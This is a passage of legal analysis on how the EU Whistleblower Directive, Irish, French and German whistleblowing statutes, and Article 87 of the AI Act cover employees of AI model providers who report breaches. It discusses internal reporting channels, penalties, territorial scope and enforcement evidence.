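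- In January 2026 the Commission opened a case over Slovakia's plan to replace its whistleblower protection office. It closed the case on 8 July after Slovakia repealed the law, according to ta3's *Eurokomisia ukončila konanie voči Slovensku. Ocenila, že štát bleskovo zrušil rušenie ÚOO* (2026), a Slovak television report.

The civil society group Whistleblower-Netzwerk has complained to the Commission about Germany, according to Nowers in *Conformity Check*.

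National authorities disagree among themselves. In April 2026 their European network, NEIWA (2026), sent the Commission a list of its members' proposals for the evaluation of the Directive. One would explicitly exempt business groups, at least from the 249-worker limit on sharing. Another would allow companies with fewer than 250 workers to use the group channel. A third would instead make clear that a group channel may supplement the local one but never replace it.

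For now, a subsidiary in a state that permits group channels can comply with national law by relying on one. A worker there would struggle to demand a local channel, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on a private employer. In November 2021, however, European Commission officials warned states that were about to miss the transposition deadline that evolving case law might let employees rely on the Directive against private companies, according to the Commission's minutes.

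### The rules applied to an invented group

Suppose a provider of general-purpose models has 4,000 workers at its parent company in San Francisco and three EU subsidiaries, with 300 workers in Dublin, 120 in Paris and 35 in Munich. The parent runs a hotline for the whole group. The table compares the Commission's reading with a hypothetical looser rule under which a group hotline is enough for every subsidiary. The looser rule does not describe the law of Ireland, France or Germany.

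| Company | Commission's reading | Looser national reading |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 4,000 workers | No duty under the Directive | No duty under the Directive |
| Dublin, 300 workers | Needs its own channel; may hire an outside operator but may not share resources | Group hotline is enough |
| Paris, 120 workers | Needs its own channel; may share resources and, on the four conditions, use the parent's investigators | Group hotline is enough |
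| Munich, 35 workers | No duty | No duty |

The channel duty comes from national statutes for companies in the member states, so being a provider under the AI Act does not subject the San Francisco company to it. Under the looser reading, the company's hotline would still have to meet the standards in Article 9 of the Whistleblower Directive for the Dublin and Paris staff.

The three subsidiaries together employ 455 people, but the employee threshold applies to each company separately, so the Munich company does not have to set up a channel. Its staff can still report to an authority, or to the group hotline if the parent company opens it to them.

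How a company counts its staff can matter near the threshold. The European Commission recommended the EU's 2003 definition of small and medium-sized enterprises as a guide, although it was asked about the equivalent threshold for public bodies. That definition counts part-time staff as fractions. It also adds together the staff of linked companies, which, taken literally, would give Munich a headcount of 4,455. The Commission can hardly have intended this for private groups, since it insists on treating each company separately.

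Legal form also matters because, in the Commission's view, a legal entity must have its own legal personality, which a branch office normally lacks. If the Munich office were a branch of the Dublin company, its 35 workers would count as Dublin's, and Dublin would have to let them use its channel. If the group split the Dublin company into two companies of 150 workers each, the two could share resources.

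Suppose an engineer in Dublin reports that the model's technical documentation leaves out a failed safety test. Staff in San Francisco ran the test and wrote the documentation. On the Commission's reading, the Dublin handler must acknowledge the report, assess it and give feedback. But nobody in Dublin can correct a document that the San Francisco staff control, so the handler would have to ask the engineer to agree to the facts being passed on to them.

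Morrison Foerster objects that the Directive doesn't require such consent, and that such a requirement could prevent effective investigation of serious cases. The objection is partly right, because Article 16 protects only the engineer's identity, and nothing in the Directive expressly forbids passing on facts that identify nobody. But where the facts alone would reveal who reported them, Article 16 does require consent.

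This situation may be unusual for most multinationals, but at a provider that develops its models in San Francisco, almost every report about training or testing would raise it. The Dublin channel would then be useful mainly for letting the engineer decide whether headquarters is told about the report. Under the looser reading, the report goes straight to headquarters, and an engineer who wants to avoid that has to go to an authority.

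### Who is protected

Protection from retaliation does not depend on whether the employer must have a channel, so the 35 people in Munich have it as much as the 300 in Dublin. It is less clear whether people outside the EU or on foreign contracts are protected.

Koivula and Koch write that the professional relationship "must be governed by EU law". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support organisation that Koch founded, takes a similar view in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), which limits protection to people whose contracts are "governed under EU law".

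Article 4 contains no such condition. In the EU's consolidated text, it covers anyone in the private or public sector who learned of a breach "in a work-related context", and it lists the groups that member states must include at a minimum. For employees, the list refers to Article 45(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on the free movement of workers. The Court of Justice defines a worker under Article 45 by what the person does, so the law named in the contract does not determine whether someone is a worker.

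Koivula and Koch's examples are broader than their condition. They consider people protected if they are based in the EU on a non-EU contract, or based elsewhere on an EU employment contract. In effect, either the workplace or the contract has to be in the EU. This test fits Article 4 better than one based on the contract alone, as four cases show.

Article 4 has no express territorial limit, so its wording does not expressly exclude a researcher in San Francisco on a US contract. But free movement of workers concerns employment with a link to the Union, and a Californian court would be unlikely to apply an Irish or French whistleblowing statute to a dismissal in California. AIWI concludes that a California-based employee may report to the AI Office but gets no EU protection from retaliation, which is almost certainly right in practice.

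AIWI's wording would exclude a worker in Paris whose contract is governed by Californian law, while Koivula and Koch would include them. The second view is more convincing. Under the Rome I Regulation, the EU's rules on which law governs a contract, a choice of foreign law cannot deprive employees of the mandatory protection of the country where they habitually work. Article 24 of the Directive also prevents an employment contract from waiving the Directive's rights. The worker may still lack a channel, because the Paris company may not have to open its own channel to them if the San Francisco parent is the real employer.

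There is also some support for covering the reverse case, a researcher in San Francisco whom the Dublin company employs under Irish law. In *Boukhalfa* (1996), the Court of Justice applied free-movement rules to a Belgian employee of the German embassy in Algiers because the employment had a sufficiently close link with German law. Whether a national whistleblowing statute covers such a researcher depends on its terms.

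A self-employed contractor who does safety testing in Paris falls under Article 4(1)(b). Article 4(1)(d) adds anyone who works under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It does not refer to the Treaty, so read literally it covers a data labeller in Nairobi who works for one of the provider's suppliers. But a ban on retaliation is of little use if no court in the EU can enforce it against the Kenyan employer. National law may fall short even inside the EU, since the European Commission found in 2024 that several member states had left out groups such as contractors or suppliers.

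Article 4(2) covers former employees who report information from their old job, however long ago they left. An engineer who leaves the Dublin company in 2026 can report in 2028 and challenge a bad reference or an industry blacklisting. Someone who left the San Francisco parent and now works for another company in Paris is in a harder position. If the new employer punishes the report, a French court could probably apply French law, but if the old employer sues in California for breach of a confidentiality agreement, the Directive is unlikely to help much.

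### Providers that do their safety research elsewhere

The AI Act applies to a provider wherever it is based, but the Directive's channel duty and protection mostly do not apply outside the EU. If the people who run a provider's safety tests work in San Francisco, EU law neither guarantees them an internal channel nor protects them from dismissal. The same is true in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. So a provider could comply with every national channel law even though none of its safety researchers has a channel under EU law.

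Staff in the EU can fill part of the gap, because Article 5(2) covers breaches in another organisation with which a person is in contact through work. An engineer in Dublin who learns of a breach at the San Francisco parent from shared test logs can therefore report it and keep the Directive's protection. Article 4(4) extends the protection to colleagues who could suffer retaliation and to people who help with the report. In principle this could include a colleague in San Francisco, though enforcing the protection there would be difficult. EU staff can report only what the company lets them see, so a provider that keeps evaluation results within its US teams reduces the number of protected people who could reveal a problem.

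Researchers in the United States have to rely mainly on American law. AIWI notes that the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission may protect them if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders, but this would not cover every safety breach. AIWI also expected California's attorney general to open a reporting channel under SB 53, a state law on AI.

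An outsider needs the number of workers at each of a provider's EU companies to find out which of them must have a channel. A figure for "staff in Europe" is not enough, since it may combine several subsidiaries and include staff in London, outside the EU. The best public source is usually a subsidiary's annual accounts, because EU accounting rules require most limited companies to state their average number of employees. That figure is often a year or more out of date. A start-up that averaged 40 employees last year may have 70 now, so accounts that show fewer than 50 do not prove that a fast-growing company has no duty today.

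## National laws in Ireland, France and Germany, and evidence on how they work

Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for hindering reports, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings and breaching confidentiality, but not for missing a deadline or having no internal channel. Each state therefore decides what penalty, if any, applies to those last two failures. Ireland, France and Germany matter most to providers of general-purpose models, because several US companies have their European base in Ireland, Mistral is based in France, and Germany is the EU's largest economy.

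General EU law slightly limits the states' freedom. In *Commission v Greece* (1989), which concerned unpaid levies on maize, the Court of Justice held that states must back EU rules with effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties even where the rules mention none. A state that attached no consequence to a missing channel would struggle to meet that standard. But enforcing the standard requires a court case, and the Commission does not appear to have brought one on this point.

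### Penalties for a missing channel

The table gives the highest basic penalties in each country.

| Conduct | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no internal channel | €250,000, two years in prison, or both | No specific penalty | €20,000 |
| Hindering a report | €250,000, two years in prison, or both | €15,000 and one year in prison | €50,000 |
| Retaliation | €250,000, two years in prison, or both | €45,000 and three years in prison | €50,000 |
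| Revealing the reporting person's identity | €75,000, two years in prison, or both | €30,000 and two years in prison | €50,000 |

The Irish penalties are in section 14A of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, a section added by the Protected Disclosures (Amendment) Act 2022. It is an offence to fail to "establish, maintain and operate" a channel, so having a hotline that nobody answers could also be an offence. The figures in the table apply only after a jury trial. In the lower court, the maximum fine is €5,000.

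France regulates whistleblowing through the Sapin II law of 9 December 2016, which the Waserman law of 21 March 2022 amended to transpose the Directive. Article 8 of Sapin II requires companies with 50 or more employees to have a reporting procedure, but the law sets no fine for lacking one. A prosecutor could argue that a company without a procedure violates Article 13, which punishes anyone who obstructs a report in any way. The argument is not strong, because a worker without an internal channel can still report to an authority.

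Larger French companies face a more concrete risk, because the sanctions committee of the French anti-corruption agency can fine them up to €1 million if they lack an anti-corruption programme that includes an internal reporting system. Article 17 requires such a programme for companies with at least 500 employees and turnover above €100 million. The rule concerns corruption, so a company could comply with a hotline that a safety engineer couldn't use to report a safety problem.

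The German statute is the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023), usually shortened to HinSchG. The consultancy Projekt 29 puts the maximum fine for failing to set up or operate a channel at €20,000. For hindering a report or retaliating, the maximum for the company itself is €500,000, ten times the figure in the table. A company that sets up a channel but never tells its staff about it is arguably hindering reports, so it could face a larger fine than a company with no channel.

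The Irish and German offences concern the channel as a whole, so one late acknowledgment would probably not lead to a fine in either country. A state can go further. According to the EESC, Danish courts can also fine companies that fail to provide the required follow-up and feedback.

Germany's maximum fine of €20,000 deters companies only if they are likely enough to have to pay it. If running a channel costs about €1,055 a year, as the Commission estimated, a German company that cared only about money would set one up only if its chance of receiving the maximum fine were at least 5 percent each year. With the Irish maximum, the threshold would be about 0.4 percent. For a large AI developer, both the cost of a channel and the German fine are trivial, so the fine gives it hardly any reason to set one up.

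### Anonymous reports and deadlines

Irish and German companies do not have to follow up on anonymous reports. Section 5A of the Irish Act lets the recipient decide whether following up is appropriate. According to *EU Whistleblowing Directive*, a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, German companies "should" process anonymous reports but need not investigate them or design a channel that allows them. French law permits anonymous reporting, according to the EESC. In all three countries, people who report anonymously and are later identified can still be protected from retaliation.

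Workers seem to want to report anonymously when they can. A press release on Mondaq put the share of anonymous reports in Germany at 59 percent among one vendor's customers. The vendor sells systems that allow anonymous reporting, so its customers are probably not typical, but the figure suggests that a provider that refuses anonymous reports would lose many reports.

Ireland and Germany use the Directive's deadlines unchanged. Under Decree 2022-1284, France counts the seven days for acknowledging a report as working days. A Paris company that receives an engineer's report on Monday 7 September 2026 therefore has until Wednesday 16 September to acknowledge it, two days longer than under the Directive. An auditor who applied the French rule everywhere would accept some late acknowledgments in Ireland.

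None of the three countries shortens the three-month limit for feedback. Five member states do, according to the *2026 Report on Whistleblower Directive Transposition Across the EU* (2026), a comparison by the software vendor WeMoral. Irish authorities can close reports that are clearly minor, but IoD Ireland, an association of company directors, points out that the Irish Act does not expressly give employers the same power.

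The three laws differ more on what happens after the first feedback, where the Directive's articles give workers few rights. In Ireland, a worker who asks in writing is entitled to further feedback every three months until the case closes. In France, the company must inform the worker in writing when it closes the case. German law adds no comparable duty for companies, so a worker there may hear that an enquiry is under way and never learn how it ended.

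Section 11 of Germany's HinSchG normally requires a company to delete its documentation of a report three years after the procedure ends, while Irish and French law set no fixed period. Anyone checking how a German company handled a report may therefore find no records after the three years.

### Who checks, and where a report about AI goes

Germany has the clearest arrangement. The Federal Office of Justice took over responsibility for administrative offences under the HinSchG on 9 April 2025, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Germany*. The Federal Office also houses the federal external reporting office. According to Projekt 29, when a worker turns to the external office, the Federal Office asks the company whether it has an internal channel and can prove it. Projekt 29 sells compliance services and has an interest in making this sound alarming. If its account is right, the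 check depends on somebody reporting, so a company whose staff have never heard of the external office is unlikely to be asked.

Compliance with the German rules may need more checking. As the law approached its first anniversary, the campaign group Whistleblower-Netzwerk complained that many companies and municipalities still had no channel, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *NGO Criticizes Lack of Review on Whistleblowing Law Transposition Anniversary*. The group did not say how many.

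Ireland and France have no dedicated inspectorate for internal channels. In Ireland, penalties require a criminal prosecution. In France, the anti-corruption agency checks the programmes of larger companies, and the Defender of Rights, an independent authority, advises whistleblowers and certifies their status but does not inspect employers. The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) told the Commission that many national authorities cannot themselves fine an employer for having no channel. Transparency International's *Whistleblowing authorities in Europe* found no country whose institutions fully perform every necessary function, including monitoring compliance.

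A worker who wants to report a breach of the AI Act to a national authority may not know which one is responsible. Each country has an office that can take the report or pass it on:

- **Ireland:** the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who directs reports to the competent authority.
- **France:** the Defender of Rights, who does the same.
- **Germany:** the federal external reporting office.

For a report about a general-purpose model, each of these is an indirect route, because only the European Commission can enforce the rules on such models. The Irish, French and German statutes also protect people who report directly to a competent EU institution, but the Commission found in 2024 that some member states had not explicitly provided for this protection.

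The Irish Act sets a higher standard for reports to a national authority than for internal reports, whereas the Directive applies the same standard to both. Under the Act, a worker who reports internally need only reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing, but one who reports to an authority must also reasonably believe that it is substantially true. An engineer who has seen one suspicious gap in the test logs might therefore meet the standard for an internal report but not for an external one.

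### Whether the three laws cover the AI Act

As enacted, none of the three statutes names the AI Act, because all three predate it. This matters little in Ireland and France. Section 5 of the Irish Act covers failure to comply with any legal obligation other than one under the worker's own contract, so it includes duties under a directly applicable EU regulation such as the AI Act. The French definition covers any breach of EU law, and the EESC notes that it also includes threats to the public interest where nobody has broken a rule. An engineer at Mistral who believed that a lawful release was dangerous could therefore have protection in France that the Directive does not require.

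The French definition protects only people who report in good faith and without direct financial reward, whereas the reporting person's motive is irrelevant under the Directive. This is a drawback because an employer might try to argue that an engineer reported out of resentment over a missed promotion.

The omission matters more in Germany, because section 2 of the HinSchG lists the areas of law that a report may concern. Some breaches of the AI Act would fit existing entries, such as product safety or data protection, but a provider's failure to keep complete technical documentation does not obviously fit any of them. Unless Article 87 is enough by itself to cover such reports, the German legislature has to add the AI Act to the list. Anyone considering a report in Germany should therefore check the current wording of section 2 before relying on it.

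By mid-2024 the EU had added four laws to the Directive's annex of EU laws, including the Digital Markets Act. The European Commission found that several states had failed to update their own laws to match. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to that Act without adding it to the annex, so a state that updates its own list of covered laws only to match the annex would still leave out the AI Act.

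### Late laws and faulty laws

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified complete national laws by the 2021 deadline. Ireland and France followed in 2022 and Germany in 2023. On 6 March 2025 the Court of Justice ordered five states to pay for being late (Court of Justice of the EU, *Failure to fulfil obligations*, 2025). Reuters reported the amounts as €34 million for Germany, €2.3 million for the Czech Republic, €1.75 million for Hungary and up to €500,000 each for Estonia and Luxembourg (Meijer, 2025). Luxembourg's amount was €375,000, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*. The Court had already ruled against Poland in April 2024.

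Germany's penalty for passing its whistleblowing law late was 1,700 times the maximum fine that a German company risks for having no internal channel. The penalties made governments pass laws, but they were only for lateness, so they are not evidence of whether the laws are any good.

For the European Commission's July 2024 report, its staff and outside researchers compared the national laws with the Directive, using the texts of states that had declared transposition complete by 17 December 2023. They did not study how the laws worked in practice because they had no meaningful data. The report also leaves most states unnamed, so a reader cannot tell which defects are Irish, French or German.

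The report found that several states had described the punishable conduct vaguely or set fines too low to deter it. A few had defined hindering a report by a closed list of acts, which makes it harder to treat a missing or hidden channel as a hindrance. Other defects would directly affect an AI engineer. Several states had incorrectly implemented the rule that makes a justified disclosure of trade secrets lawful, and several exempted workers from confidentiality agreements only if they met extra conditions, such as good faith. One state reversed the burden of proof in retaliation cases for only two years.

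Transparency International's *How well do EU countries protect whistleblowers?* (2023) reviewed 20 national laws. According to *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026), 19 of them fell below the Directive's minimum in at least one of four areas: direct reporting to authorities, remedies, free advice and penalties.

### How the three countries score

The most detailed comparison is *Raising the Floor* (2026), written by Devine, Feinstein and colleagues at the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, with the Whistleblowing International Network. It assesses all 27 EU member states against 20 standards drawn from the Directive, human rights law and other international norms. A state received one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise. A second expert reviewed each assessment, and the scores reflect the law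 as of 31 December 2025.

The average score was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18 each, and Germany scored lowest, with 10. The table shows the results for the standards most relevant to internal channels and the workers who use them.

| Standard | Ireland | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and competent channels | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Acknowledgment, investigation and feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 |
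| Protection of identity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair rules of proof in retaliation cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary relief during proceedings | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full compensation | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for all 20 standards | 16.5 | 16 | 10 |

Germany's last place is a poor guide to its rules on internal channels, because it received full marks for the duties to acknowledge, investigate and give feedback, and lost most of its points on court proceedings and remedies. The scores also measure how the statutes are written, so a country could score well even if many of its companies ignored the law. A footnote explains that when the Government Accountability Project refers to protection "in practice", it means what a law could achieve as designed.

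All three countries received zero for their rules of proof, on which a dismissed engineer depends heavily. The score is somewhat harsh, because the study's standard requires employers to prove that a dismissal had no link at all with the report, while Article 21(5) of the Directive requires them to prove "duly justified grounds". The stricter wording comes from a recital, so a state that copied the article word for word might lose points. But the European Commission also reads the article in the stricter way, and Nowers and Terracol warn that the looser wording lets an employer find another reason for the dismissal afterwards.

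EU member states scored lowest on reports that people make as part of their ordinary job, together earning only 15 percent of the possible points. Most national laws protect such reports only if the worker uses a designated channel. This rule suits AI developers poorly, because safety testers are paid to find problems and tell their managers. If a tester in Munich writes in a routine evaluation that a model failed, and the company removes the tester from the project a week later, the tester may have no protection without a separate report through the channel. One proposal that NEIWA sent to the Commission would start protection at the first conversation with a manager.

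### What happens in practice

*How effective is whistleblower protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), a Transparency International report, draws on 19 national experts, court cases and the work of the authorities. According to Nowers, it found that penalties in national laws range from €15 to €1 million, but that authorities rarely impose them and usually set them near the bottom of the range. This suggests that the chance of a German fine is below the 5 percent at which a channel would start to pay for itself.

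The EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* covers Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania, so France is the only one of the three countries in it. EESC members consulted 84 organisations, 67 of them during visits in February and March 2026. A questionnaire received 40 replies, nine of them from France. Of the 40, 13 came from public authorities and only 4 from employers' organisations. The respondents were not a random sample, and 14 did not report any experience of whistleblowing cases since transposition. The EESC concluded that the laws were an important step forward but that major gaps remain in practice. It also found that small companies often lack the resources and expertise to run a channel well.

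The most negative evidence comes from the VoiceGuard project, whose researchers interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six states, none of them Ireland, France or Germany. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Needs Analysis Report* describes internal channels that were often a facade, with reports disappearing into a "black hole" of silence. In Luxembourg, by contrast, 80 percent of respondents felt that the recipient had handled their report professionally, compared with 12.5 percent in the other five countries. With so few interviews, each percentage represents only a handful of people, and those with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part.

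Germany has solid figures on external reports. Ralf Kölbel of LMU Munich analysed the federal external office's complete case data from July 2023 to December 2024, read a random sample of 272 reports and interviewed the staff. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office* summarises his findings. The office received 2,212 reports and initially considered the conduct described in 63 percent of them potentially punishable, but it forwarded only 342 reports, about 15 percent, to other authorities. An AI concern that a worker reports to this office may therefore not reach the AI Office.

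There appears to be no comparable data on internal channels. No public source gives the share of reports that companies in Ireland, France or Germany acknowledge within seven days or give feedback on within three months, and there seems to be no EU-wide figure either. The closest is the vendor's claim, in a press release on Mondaq, that European companies take three times as long as American ones to resolve cases. This does not measure compliance with the Directive, because a company can give feedback on time and still take a year to resolve a case.

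The data is missing because hardly anyone has to collect it. Irish public bodies must publish yearly reports on the disclosures they receive, but private companies need not. NEIWA found that even for reports to authorities, many states send the Commission partial data that nobody can compare. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* concludes that the missing data makes meaningful oversight impossible. Outsiders therefore have no industry average to compare a provider with, and would have to rely on the provider's own records.

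### The Commission's evaluation

Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive was working and whether it needed changing. In 2024 the Commission promised this report for 2026 at the latest. It asked for initial evidence in August and September 2025 and received 74 submissions. According to Nowers and Terracol, more than half came from individual whistleblowers, most of them in Ireland, and many described bad experiences. The Commission then ran a public questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026. Nowers expected the final report by the end of the year, but the evaluation was still under way in late November.

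Many respondents want a wider scope. The Directive covers only certain areas of EU law, and workers often cannot tell whether their concern falls within them. NEIWA proposes a minimum standard that would include serious breaches of national law. Its members particularly want corruption added, and one authority said that most of the reports it receives concern national law. Stakeholders told the EESC that workplace problems should also be covered. For someone at an AI company, a wider scope would matter most when the Directive covers only part of what they want to report. For example, an engineer who suspects that managers hid a failed test and also misled investors about it should not need a lawyer to work out which of these concerns the Directive covers.

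Campaigners fear that a revision would instead weaken the Directive. The Commission is trying to reduce administrative burdens on business, and Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask for the threshold for internal channels to rise from 50 to 250 workers. In the invented group with 300 workers in Dublin and 120 in Paris, the Directive would then require a channel only at the Dublin company. More small developers of powerful models would also be exempt. If the Commission's cost estimate is roughly right, companies would save little. Sharing channels would be a milder way to help small companies, and the EESC recommends exploring shared or sector-level ones.

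Nowers and Terracol would rather not amend the directive. They argue that most failures come from poor national laws and weak enforcement, which the Commission can tackle with guidance and infringement cases. The authorities in NEIWA are more willing to amend it, but some members' proposals would not help whistleblowers. One would protect only reports that the recipient considers sufficiently substantiated, so workers would not know whether they were protected until after they reported. Another would allow up to a year for feedback in extremely complex cases, which would include many disputes about model evaluations.

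On most points the campaigners' caution seems sensible, since a revision could easily do more harm than good. Their approach works less well for the missing penalty. Guidance cannot add an offence to Article 23, and an infringement case based on the general principle from *Commission v Greece* would be slow and uncertain. NEIWA's proposal for minimum sanctions would address the problem directly, but only if the amended article expressly covered missing channels and missed deadlines. National parliaments can also act without waiting for the EU, as those in Ireland and Denmark have done.

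## Article 87 of the AI Act: which AI concerns became reportable

Germany's parliament closed one of the gaps in its whistleblowing law, the HinSchG, in July 2026. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which implements the AI Act, added breaches of that Act to the list in section 2. The change took effect on 29 July, four days before Article 87. Where a state has a similar list and has not updated it, workers have to rely on Article 87 itself.

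### One sentence and one recital

Article 87 provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to "the protection of persons reporting such infringements". The reason given in Recital 172 is that people who report infringements of the AI Act "should be protected under the Union law". The recital does not explain how the article works or who has duties under it.

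The reference to "reporting" applies the Directive's rules on channels, deadlines and follow-up, and the reference to "protection" applies its ban on retaliation and reversed burden of proof.

The phrase "infringements of this Regulation" has no exceptions, so it covers the whole AI Act, including rules that the EU adds later. A company that develops a model often also runs a chatbot built on it, and its staff can now report breaches of several sets of rules:

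- the bans on certain uses of AI, such as systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities;
- the duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 55;
- the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, under which, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) explains, chatbots have to tell users that they are dealing with AI;
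- two further bans, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so someone who reports today that a recruitment tool does not meet them is reporting a potential breach at most.

Amendments can also narrow what people can report. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the July 2026 amendment, they now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A report that colleagues know too little about AI therefore now describes a breach only if the company has failed to take such measures.

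### Why the AI Act is missing from the Directive's Annex

The EU usually extends the Directive by adding a law to its Annex, which lists the EU laws that reports may concern. The EU's consolidated text shows six such additions by the end of 2024. One is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the conduct of the largest online platforms. The full title of EUR-Lex's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) includes the Directive among the laws it amends. Article 51 of the DMA, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's online copy, adds it to the Annex's part on privacy and network security.

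The AI Act's title lists nine laws that the Act amends, but not the Directive. Parliament and Council were still amending the Directive's Annex through other laws at the time. On the day they signed the AI Act, they also signed a directive on companies' duties towards human rights and the environment that amended the Annex.

The AI Act has not been added to the Annex since. The German law of July 2026 cites the Directive in a version that dates from June 2024. The Digital Omnibus could have added it, but its full title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), names only three regulations. Article 87 is also not among the 11 changes to the AI Act that the independent guide lists.

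The omission could matter for small companies, because Article 8(4) lifts the 50-worker threshold only for businesses that fall under the laws in Parts I.B and II of the Annex. These laws mainly concern financial services, money laundering and some areas of transport. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets is in Part I.B, so a crypto-asset firm with 12 workers needs an internal channel, while an AI developer of the same size does not.

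Adding the AI Act to the Annex would not by itself remove the 50-worker threshold. The threshold would still apply if the EU put the Act next to the DMA in Part I.J. It would disappear only if legislators chose Part I.B or Part II, and neither is an obvious place for a law on AI.

Some AI developers with fewer than 50 workers may still need an internal reporting channel. Article 8(4) of the Whistleblower Directive removes the 50-worker threshold for entities covered by the EU laws listed in Part II of its annex. These include the Market Abuse Regulation, which applies to companies whose shares trade on an EU exchange. Read literally, Article 8(4) would require a listed developer with 30 workers to have a channel, and Article 87 would let its staff use it to report breaches of the AI Act. National laws may treat the exception more narrowly.

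The AI Act's absence from the Annex also makes the Directive awkward to apply. Article 5 defines a breach by reference to the laws and areas in Article 2, which refers to the Annex. Taken alone, that definition leaves out the AI Act. Article 87 can have an effect only if a court reads the definition as if the Annex listed the Act.

### The year without protection

For a year from August 2025, Article 87 did not protect an engineer who reported a provider for breaching Article 53 or 55, even though the rules in those articles were already binding.

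*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes confidentiality as the primary safeguard during that year. Confidentiality is a much weaker safeguard than the ban on retaliation, because it is of little use once the employer works out who made the report.

The Directive already protected reports about AI that also fell under one of its existing areas, such as product safety or data protection. AIWI went further in November 2025, arguing that the Directive already covered breaches of the AI Act because the Act is itself a product-safety law.

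This argument has some merit. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the AI Act's conformity assessment system as modelled on EU product-safety legislation. But Article 2(1)(a) of the Directive covers breaches of the laws set out in its Annex, not of every law that resembles product-safety law. The product-safety part of the Annex names particular laws and refers to a list of product laws in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act did not amend. AIWI's argument is weakest for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added the rules on them later in the negotiations, as what Gardhouse and colleagues call a distinct framework.

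A worker could also have tried to rely on Article 2(1)(c), which covers breaches "relating to the internal market", by arguing that any infringement of the AI Act qualifies because one of the Act's stated aims is to improve how that market functions. But many of the laws listed in the Annex share that aim, so this reading would make both Article 87 and much of the Annex unnecessary.

An engineer was safer citing a specific law that the conduct also broke. One worried about a chatbot inside a toy could cite the toy-safety rules, and one who found patients' records in the training data could cite data protection law. If a provider advertised safety tests it had never run, the engineer could cite the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law in the Annex. An engineer who knew only that the model's technical documentation was incomplete had no obvious law to cite.

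A worker who relied on AIWI's argument might still have had protection, because Article 6 requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within the Directive's scope. The argument came from a specialist organisation, which gave the worker some basis for that belief. But the Commission had publicly warned that protection would start only in August 2026, and the Law Society of Ireland had passed the warning on to lawyers. An employer could have cited the warning to argue that the belief was unreasonable.

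### Reporting now what happened earlier

The Directive protects a report made today even if the breach happened during that year. Article 5 expressly covers past breaches, and the test in Article 6 is what the person reasonably believed when reporting. This is not unfair to the employer, because the conduct was already unlawful at the time and the employer loses only the freedom to retaliate from now on.

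However, the conduct must have been a breach when it happened, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The table shows how this affects an engineer who reports that a provider left a failed test out of a model's technical documentation.

| Model released | Date of report | Does Article 87 cover the report? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | May 2026 | No; the engineer needs another law, such as one on product safety |
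| October 2025 | December 2026 | Yes |
| March 2025 | December 2026 | Only as a potential breach, if the provider is very likely to leave the gap open beyond 2 August 2027 |

The outcome is harder to predict if the engineer reported in May 2026 and the company dismissed them in September. Article 87 began to apply after the report but before the dismissal. The Court of Justice generally applies new rules to the future effects of earlier situations, which helps the engineer. The employer can reply that Article 6 sets conditions for the report itself, and that this report did not meet them when the engineer made it.

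Anyone still in the job can largely avoid this dispute by repeating the report after 2 August 2026, because the new report qualifies whether or not the earlier one did. The new report does not protect them against a demotion that the company imposed before they made it.

### Whether companies must accept these reports without a national law

Article 87 applies directly, but the Directive it refers to is addressed to the member states, so lawyers can read the article in two ways. On the first reading, every company that must have a channel has had to acknowledge and follow up on AI Act reports since 2 August 2026, even if its national statute does not cover them. On the second, Article 87 only obliges each state to extend its statute, and companies can wait until it does.

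The Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Viamex* (2008). German cattle exporters had lost EU export refunds for breaking rules on transporting live animals. Those rules were in a directive, and a regulation made the refunds conditional on following them. Although a directive cannot bind individuals by itself, the Court accepted that a regulation can in principle make a directive's provisions applicable by expressly referring to them, as long as this respects legal certainty. Article 87 contains such an express reference.

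The DMA also supports immediate effect. Under its recital 103 (Prighter, *Recital 103*, 2025), states should reflect the new Annex entry in their national laws, but transposition "is not a condition for the applicability of that Directive" to reports on the DMA. Parliament and Council evidently believed that a regulation could extend the Directive before national parliaments acted. It would be odd if the AI Act, adopted two years later, worked differently.

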